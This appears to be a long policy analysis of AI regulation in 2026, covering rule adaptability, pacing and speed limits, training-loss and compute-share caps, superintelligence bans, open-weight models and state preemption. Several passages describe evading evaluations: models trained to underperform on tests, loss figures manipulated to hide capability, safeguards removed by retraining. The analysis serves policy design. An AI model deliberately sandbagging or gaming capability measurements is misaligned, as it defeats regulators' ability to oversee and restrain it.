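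### Writing rules that can change

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say their bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). Legislators can make a law adaptable in several ways, each with a different drawback.

A broad duty, such as the duty of care in the Senate draft that Stan described, goes out of date most slowly because it applies to next year's models without amendment. But it can be unclear what the duty requires, and American regulators have less freedom to settle that than they used to. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency. Congress can reduce the risk of a court rejecting the regulator's interpretation by expressly giving the regulator power to define a term.

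Regulators can also be slow. The FRONTIER Act's July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main regulations but would require the ordinary procedure, which normally means publishing a draft, inviting comments and answering them. The US Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal regulations in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average. Public comments slow the process, but they also help officials find mistakes.

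Technical standards can go into more detail than a statute, and engineers can revise them without a legislative vote. They can still take years, as the European delay shows. Companies also supply many of the experts who write them, so they help write the tests they will later have to pass.

Fixed review dates guarantee a review of the rules but not a change to them. The FRONTIER text calls for a review of its coverage thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. If developers made a breakthrough the day after one review, the response could take 30 months. By then, the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown more than 300-fold if METR's recent trend continued. The Under Secretary could act sooner but would not have to, and could not lower the compute threshold because the text only allows increases. A better rule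 would require an early review whenever a serious incident or test result showed that the thresholds had missed a dangerous model.

The bill's rules for independent verifiers depend on events as well as dates. A verifier would have to explain in its licence application how its methods would keep pace with changes in the technology. If those methods became obsolete, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence. This gives verifiers a strong incentive to stay up to date, but the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations could do the work.

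An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). METR's trend would double ten times in three years, an increase of about 1,000-fold, so it makes sense not to commit to a longer period.

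Congress does not always renew even laws that most members support. In 2025, a law protecting companies that shared information about hacking lapsed for several weeks during a government shutdown. Legislators should therefore consider what happens if a law is not renewed. States regain their powers when a ban on state laws expires, but the end of a testing requirement means that nobody has to test.

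The last option is to tie duties to what a model can do, so that they start when the danger appears. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies already do this in their safety frameworks. Without a law, however, a company can weaken the thresholds it sets for itself. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* covers a change to a policy that had been understood as a promise to stop building models if their abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

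A legal trigger would be harder to soften, but the tests behind it become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in 2020, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, and a law that took effect at 95% would never have applied to a model that hadn't cheated. METR's own test came close to its limit in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, near the most it could measure without new tasks. Legislators should therefore define the trigger as an ability, such as breaking into a defended network without help, and let the regulator choose and replace the test.

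### Staff who can keep the rules current

All these methods move work from legislators to officials, who need to understand the technology even though most of the expertise is inside the companies.

The FRONTIER text would make this especially difficult at the start. Within the same 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for verifiers and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. The office that would do this does not exist yet, and the US government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, so many of the new staff would arrive with less than half the time left. The bill would let the Under Secretary set up expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but only to advise on verifiers' licences.

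Congress could deal with this cheaply by funding and staffing the office before the deadlines start. It could also let the office borrow specialists from universities and national laboratories. Borrowing them from AI companies would be faster but would create conflicts of interest. An agency that relies on its first group of experts for ten years will also fall behind, so it needs money for retraining and for regular access to new models.

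### Slowing development instead

If law can't speed up enough, governments could slow the technology down, which supporters call pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that pacing means choosing a speed that security and institutions can handle, while a pause stops progress and later restarts it. But he warns that nobody has yet defined how pacing would operate, which lets opponents attack it for things its supporters do not want.

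*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more narrowly as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed. Under either definition, pacing addresses both timing problems, because it gives officials more time to write rules and everyone more time to find out what existing models do. However, researchers cannot learn everything from existing models, because some faults may appear only in more capable ones. The benefit of waiting therefore shrinks unless people use the time well.

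In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes federal legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To apply such a limit, a regulator would have to measure capability, for example by the length of the tasks a model can do. It might then let that length double once a year for a company's best model, instead of every 3.6 months. A company could evade the limit by training a model to do badly on the tests, or by improving it in areas the tests do not cover. It could also test a basic version and give its own engineers a version with better tools.

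Supporters can answer that embedded evaluators would catch some of this, because they would see the model in use. Timing is a bigger weakness, because if the speed limits also had to wait 18 months, they would apply to models far beyond those Congress had in mind. A legislature that thinks speed is dangerous should put those limits into force first.

### Limits on training loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed training loss as a more exact measure. Training loss is a language model's average penalty when it predicts text, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that models get most of their intelligence from learning to predict, so their loss on text they have not seen is a good guide to their general ability.

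OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right fragment rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, when that probability would reach about 50%.

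He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's method of checking a model's written reasoning.

Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total penalty of 120. If one divides the page into 120 fragments and the other into 160, their average losses per fragment are 1.00 and 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,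 think that a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for all companies.

Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. For example, a very capable model might never use the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. A subtler trick would be to give the right answer a probability of one in a million for just 1% of fragments. If a model with a loss of 0.70 did this, its average loss would rise to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 0.83, and it would appear less capable than the model that made the mathematical discoveries. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that its training had suppressed.

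Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, also objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Loss measures the first round of training but not reinforcement learning, the later training by reward. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
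| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, three Claude Sonnet models had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's third objection follows from this. If a rule limits only the first round of training, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares this worry but warns that Anthropic's own scores for its models' behavior shouldn't be taken too literally.

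Kaplan therefore proposes combining measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, but two of them are harder to measure than loss. METR and Anthropic have shown how hard it is to tell whether research has become twice as fast.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still support a limit on loss as a first standard that companies could improve. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and that these discoveries could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ended or a company broke it. They would therefore also limit research on training methods.

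Kaplan also says that loss is a far better measure of a model's ability than training compute. Legislators could reasonably require developers to report their models' loss on shared texts now, under audit, and wait to see how well it predicts dangerous abilities before using it as a legal limit.

### Auditing how companies divide their computing power

Another approach is to regulate research rather than models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting what share of its computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers would cut research to 19% and raise customer use to 51%. It could also use more for safety. This would cost companies less than a pause because they could sell the computing power they no longer used for research.

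A longer version by Dean and Larsen, with the same title, explains the accounting. The company logs each job's owner, the chips used and the time taken, and people and AI classify the job. About every two weeks, the company publishes the totals and an outside auditor checks them. The company also describes about 30 projects that it says do not advance capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their use of computing power. If 10% of the computing power reported for such projects were really going to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 would be misclassified is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

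A company could classify capabilities research as safety work, and much research is both. The company could also have capabilities research done on computers outside the system. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

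A limit on the share of computing power used for research also weakens as a company's total computing power grows. Cutting research from 64% to 15% of the total reduces it by a factor of 4.3, but if the company doubled its computing power every year, research would return to its original amount in about two years. The authors estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by only about a year. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

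Companies have started to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers computing power, AI's share of AI research, and how well people oversee AI agents. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop, and Anthropic has already dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such limits with a rule that AI research may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old. That rule directly slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Its effect would come later, though, and a company might evade it by disguising research as product development. The authors slightly prefer a limit on computing power but would ideally combine the two.

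California State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. From April 2027 it would limit the share of computing power that very large developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the waiting period would run from the developer's last change to the model's weights. A company might therefore avoid restarting the wait by leaving the weights alone and improving the software around them.

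The April start is less than four months after introduction, or about one doubling on METR's trend, but the legislature would have to act unusually fast to meet that date. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the government could also limit how far and how fast capabilities advance, and adjust those limits over time. He endorses the bill, though he says that a year ago he would have feared it would be implemented badly.

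### Banning superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Supporters of a ban think that speed limits only postpone the danger. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, building one two years later is not much safer. A ban also does not require officials to decide what speed is safe.

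They would still have to decide what is forbidden. Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, and testing afterwards may be too late, so the ban would depend mostly on the precursor traits. If those are defined broadly, the ban would cover useful products. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If they are defined narrowly, a company could build several systems that each lack one trait and connect them later. Supporters could reply that the law should treat connected systems as one, but it would then have to define which connections count.

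Amodei opposes any complete stop to AI development because authoritarian states might build AI first, and because he thinks companies can build it safely and its benefits will be great. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing to China.

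In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement is easier to inspect than a level of intelligence because it is something companies do. But developers already use AI to help build its successors, so the law would have to specify how much AI help is allowed. It could cap the share of research that AI performs, but a company could then nominally comply by having employees approve ideas and experiments they had barely read.

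## Costs of strict rules, downloadable models and foreign developers

Speed limits, audits and licences can all reduce risk and still have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. Critics usually point to one of four drawbacks. Companies spend money on compliance, and the public waits longer for useful products. Small companies may give up and leave the market to the largest ones. Officials also gain power over what people may research and publish. A rule that has one of these drawbacks may largely avoid another. A secret power to block models creates hardly any paperwork but gives officials a great deal of control, while a compulsory annual audit creates much more paperwork but gives them far less control.

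If developers can escape a rule by publishing their models' weights or working in another country, the public still faces these drawbacks but gets less protection.

### What Italy's ChatGPT ban did to programmers

The best natural experiment on losing access to generative AI took place in Italy in 2023. On 31 March the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Nobody had time to prepare and neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare how programmers' output changed in Italy and elsewhere. For example, if output fell by 10% in Italy and by 2% in the comparison countries over the same days, they would attribute the other eight percentage points to the ban. This method is called difference-in-differences.

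Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered, a loss of about one working day per programmer. Italians also made significantly more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

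Later work found smaller and less uniform effects. *Beyond Code* (2025) put the fall immediately after the ban at 8.7%. Searches for "VPN", a tool that makes a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and dropped back afterwards, so some programmers covered by the ban probably still had ChatGPT, and the true loss may be larger. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got through less of their routine work. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot stayed available throughout, as did Claude and Bard, so the studies measure only the loss of ChatGPT.

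These results suggest that when an official suspends a model people already use, the suspension causes a short, sharp disruption, followed by workarounds. The disruption would probably be worse today, because companies now give models whole tasks. The results do not apply well to licensing, which delays a new model but leaves programmers with the old one.

### Delays and compliance costs in Europe

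Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, writes that European regulation has delayed product launches and discouraged investment, but gives no figures. One delayed product was Meta's AI assistant, which launched in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU about 18 months later, in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to iPhones in the EU about five months later.

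Meta's main obstacle was data protection law, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Neither company was waiting for a safety test. These cases show how long a company may hold back a product when it is unsure what the law allows, but they are little help in estimating how long a review of a frontier model would take. A company in dispute with a regulator also has some reason to let a delay inconvenience its customers.

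Figures on compliance spending are also unreliable. In 2021, before the AI Act had any rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission forecast that it would cost the maker of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. In a 2025 survey for Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in lighter rules, European companies estimated that compliance took about 40% of their IT spending. That share includes every kind of compliance, from privacy to security. Nobody can yet measure the cost of the Act's high-risk duties, because they don't start until December 2027.

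By a rough calculation for the largest models, a review as big as Apollo's study at OpenAI would cost about $600,000 in staff time. That is 0.06% of a $1 billion research budget, but 60% of the revenue of a five-person firm that earns $1 million, and it could put such a firm out of business. For a frontier developer, waiting for an answer would cost far more than the review itself.

### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

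That difference is the basis of the argument that licensing protects incumbents. Lyons adds that licence requirements force companies to make their products more alike, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) argues that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead.

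In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they had not. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

A company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good. But there is some evidence that a demanding law can help large firms even when nobody intends it to. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15% when the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The sites mostly kept the big suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

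That law applied to firms of every size, whereas SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their heavier duties only on large developers. This answers much of the objection about start-ups, but it doesn't help a company about to outgrow the exemption, which has to pay for its first audit while competing with rivals that have had compliance departments for years.

Incumbents can also use their influence to get a weak law. In October Hashim wrote that Anthropic's draft bill read as if the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns, and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. But Anthropic also recommends a lower compute threshold, which it says would burden it more than most competitors. Since self-interest can lead a company to support either weak or strict rules, legislators learn more from whom a bill would burden and who would write the tests than from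 who supports it.

### Power over speech and research

Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that models are information products, closer to publications than to medicines. He points out that advance review of books by former national security officials, though very narrow in scope, has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts. He also asks how Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department would have gone if the government could have held up everything the company wanted to release.

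This is the hardest of the four drawbacks to dismiss, because in June the government pulled two Anthropic models without publishing any standard. Even with published criteria and quick access to a judge, a company that needs a favourable decision next spring will hesitate to criticise the people who make it.

The power to regulate AI research could matter even more. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI development, and so effectively ban fully automated AI research.

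The closest evidence on how requiring permission affects research comes from biology. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on work with listed dangerous microbes and toxins, including laboratory registration and staff background checks. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. Research continued, but the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. Some of that fall was probably due to an enormous rise in funding, since new money often goes first to new buildings and researchers new to the field.

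University researchers rarely train models large enough for a frontier-model law to cover, so they would seldom need a licence themselves. But many depend on models whose weights others have published.

### Why downloadable models are hard to regulate

Downloadable models have real benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Mozilla campaigns for openness and picks examples that support it, but large companies were unlikely to build either product. Published weights also lower prices because any company with enough servers can offer the same model.

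They weaken most of the rules that legislators have designed with online services in mind.

| Rule | Online service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Covers the product that users will get | Also has to cover what others could turn the model into |
| Emergency order | Switches the model off | Stops official downloads; existing copies keep working |
| Monitoring and incident reports | The operator can see misuse | The developer sees nothing unless somebody tells it |
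| Liability | The operator can charge for the risk and drop bad customers | The developer may earn nothing from a download and cannot choose who makes it |

One example is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in the summer of 2026. Forkast reports that the model's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that people can copy them to other sites or run them on machines with no internet connection. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Even if the safeguards had worked, a user could have removed them by training the model further.

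The same evaluation suggests that K3 was well short of the best closed models. ExploitBench, one of the tests, tracks how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, which the US standards agency NIST describes as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. But in 41 tasks on the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so that comparison shows what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

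A model as large as K3 won't run on a laptop, so most people who want to use it have to rent chips or buy access from a hosting company. These hosts partly fill the role of the missing operator, and a law could require them to know their customers and act on signs of an attack. It wouldn't cover people who own enough chips to run the model themselves, or smaller models trained on the large one's answers.

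### How far behind they are

How long a rule on closed models can delay a risk depends on how far open models lag behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on an index of many tests and the open model's weights becoming public. By this measure, several leading open models were two to six months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was much further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3.

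Mozilla compares the length of task that models can complete and gets a lag of about 4.4 months. With task length for closed models doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, a lag of that size means that the best closed model can handle tasks

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one. For hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

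| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo on 1 December 2026, when its weights came out | 175 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind developers' internal models is probably longer.

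If these figures hold, restricting a closed model with a new hacking ability gives defenders roughly half a year to repair their software before a downloadable model has the same ability. A licensing delay might also shorten an American developer's lead over foreign competitors. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that had been on sale for 64 days. If Anthropic had waited 30 extra days for a licence, it would have lost almost half of that lead.

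That calculation assumes Moonshot would have progressed just as fast without the American model to study. Officials and competitors suspect several Chinese developers of training their models on the answers of American ones, and Forkast describes such allegations about K3. If they are right, delaying an American model would also delay the models trained on its answers, and the American company would lose less from the delay.

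### Removing a danger before the weights are public

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so prevention has to come first. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, for example, it announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Reuters). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters report, the company removed cybersecurity-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises while trying to keep the model's general programming skill.

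On Moonshot's own test, which asks a model to find and exploit software flaws, the filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% and an unfiltered version 90.5%. The earlier model scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore prevented 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth. Attack skill seems to come largely from programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

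Filtering may work better where a danger depends on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. The models kept their other abilities and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. They could still use such facts if a user supplied them. Moonshot's figures don't show how well its own filtering would withstand retraining, which a regulator should test first.

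Moonshot also said that it does not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in hacking. This standard is reasonable up to a point, because a criminal gains little from an open model that is no better than what he already has. But the operator of a closed model can close a criminal's account, so an open model can add to the danger even if it is no more capable than existing closed models.

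No American or European law required Moonshot to do this. A law could extend the practice to all developers by requiring them to compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a model before publishing its weights, and to let an outside tester try to restore what the filtering removed.

### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

Two provisions of the SAFE AI draft worry supporters of open models: a government power to block releases, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties. When California legislators passed SB 1047 in 2024, open-source companies had already complained that they would be liable for what others did with technology they couldn't control, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, made the same argument against New York's RAISE Act, predicting that large developers would stop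 releasing open models in response.

The objection has more force against SAFE AI. An official who approves an online service can later reverse the decision, but approving published weights means accepting every later version that anybody makes from them, so a cautious official would refuse. Even if the official agreed, liability might still keep the developer from publishing the weights. Suppose a logistics company downloads a model and connects it to its own computers with no monitoring, and the model breaks into a supplier's network. The developer might have to pay for damage it could not have noticed or stopped, and it may have earned nothing from the download.

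The bill's sponsors have not answered this directly. Representative Celeste Maloy, its Republican backer, argues only that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary preparation before their most powerful systems go into wide use (the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, answered the earlier complaint by saying that his bill was aimed at huge models and so would not hurt open-source developers. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024 because the leading open models are now huge.

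Supporters have better arguments. Most open models are far behind the frontier, and a law with sensible coverage thresholds would leave them alone. The lag also helps the authority, because people have often been using closed models of similar ability for months before a developer wants to publish weights. And if a published model does serious damage, someone has to bear the cost. It is fairer for that to be the developer, which chose a form of release it couldn't undo, than the supplier in the example, which had no say in the matter.

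Open release has so far continued under existing laws. Amazon published Ergo's weights in December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, which shows that a developer can meet disclosure duties and still release a model openly. SB 53 doesn't require approval or impose broad liability, so this example doesn't show how those rules would affect open release.

Legislators could narrow the liability rule. A developer whose model passed demanding tests, including attempts to retrain it for attacks, might owe damages only for faults in the weights it published. Anyone who changed the model or ran it without monitoring would be liable for the rest. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust exemption that American developers want so that they can cooperate on security. Developers that used the exemption would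 have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

### Rules and borders

Governments regulate foreign developers mostly by setting conditions for access to their own markets. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Whether this works depends on what the company would lose by leaving. A developer with millions of paying European customers will usually comply, and may apply the same precautions everywhere to avoid running two systems.

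Some developers avoid strictly regulated markets. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, did not grant rights to companies and individuals based in the EU. In January 2025 the Italian authority that had blocked ChatGPT asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, so the authority ordered a block. The order could affect DeepSeek's app, but people could still download the model's weights from sites around the world.

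If a developer keeps a model out of Europe, that prevents some harms there. A biased hiring model, for example, won't reject European applicants. But it does very little to prevent harm by users elsewhere. A criminal in another country can use the model to attack a hospital in Milan even if nobody in Italy has access to it.

Castro concludes that approval rules would burden American firms while determined criminals got similar abilities from foreign models. He compares such rules to past attempts to restrict encryption, and wants the government to focus on repairing insecure software instead. The encryption comparison only partly holds, because strong encryption was already public and worked as well abroad, while the best foreign open models are still months behind. Repairing software also takes time, which a temporary restriction on the strongest models provides.

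The United States could forbid its own companies to use Chinese models. US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to hijack or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards, and reports that several write less secure code for certain users. These are reasons to keep such models out of a power company, but a ban would not stop a criminal who has already downloaded one.

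Chinese law could bind Moonshot in a way that American law cannot. China's measures on generative AI cover services for the public in China, so they do little to control weights that foreigners download. But in October, Reuters reported that China had proposed export controls on AI technology that generates or mutates malicious software, and restrictions on tools that find software flaws automatically (InternetUA). It is unclear whether posting weights on a website would count as exporting them. If it did, Chinese developers might need permission to publish their strongest models at the same time as American developers needed it.

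### What an international agreement could add

Existing international arrangements are weak. The Seoul commitments are not binding, and CSIS describes how later summits moved from safety towards investment and adoption. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in India was called the AI Impact Summit. But governments could build on four duties that CSIS found in all nine of the frameworks it compared: write a safety plan, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

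An agreement between countries would help most with published weights, because one country's restraint achieves little if a developer in another country publishes an equally dangerous model a month later. The countries could agree on a few abilities in biology and hacking that no downloadable model should have, and on how to test for them. Compliance would be easier to check than with a limit on research or computing power, because anyone can download published weights and test them. But a breach could not be undone, so the countries would also have to share test results before publication.

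An international agreement could start by covering only the publication of models. The strongest open models in Raschka's comparison are Chinese and American, and neither government wants criminals to have better hacking tools. Both countries could still build such tools for their own use, which makes the agreement less ambitious but easier to sign.

Earlier export controls show why careful drafting matters. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty countries coordinate their controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added software for breaking into computers. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools and information they needed to fix flaws, and the members added exemptions in 2017. China is not a member, and the arrangement's controls exempt software in the public domain, so copying them for AI would leave out openly downloadable models, which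 cross borders most easily.

### One national rule or fifty?

Developers release one model for the whole United States, so a strict rule in California affects users in Texas, much as a European rule can affect American users. One solution is preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter.

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that differing state rules raise costs without making anyone safer. Dean Ball asserts in a draft federal statute that a patchwork of rules on how developers design, train and release models discourages innovation and fragments safety practices, with start-ups and open-source developers suffering most. His draft would still let states regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection and crime. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a similar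 argument for a discussion draft in Congress that would set one federal baseline for frontier development. There is also a democratic argument, since California's legislature may set the rules for AI models used throughout the country, while about eight in nine Americans live in other places and cannot vote for it.

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how they differ. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a developer that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Costs rise more when states define the same thing in incompatible ways, or when one state requires a disclosure that another forbids. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills, but for frontier models the patchwork is so far mostly a forecast, because the three enacted frontier laws that AEI describes are similar and mainly cover very large companies.

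CSIS sees the states as places to test rules, and thinks a federal law should draw on their experience. Illinois, for instance, will find out how compulsory audits work before Congress has to decide on them. States can also act when Congress doesn't. The sponsors of the SAFE AI draft describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards (the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs).

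If a national law replaces state rules, the content of the new rules matters more than their uniformity. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws so broadly. In June, a safety group complained that the three-year override drafted by Obernolte and Trahan came with too little protection against "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call).

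None of the three main bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The administration can still pressure states without a new statute. Its AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission review whether state rules interfere with its work.

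If Congress does return to preemption to secure a compromise, timing will matter as much as wording. If a law overrode state rules as soon as the president signed it but its own duties started 18 months later, as most of those in the SAFE AI draft would, developers would be subject to neither in the meantime. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping each state rule in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.
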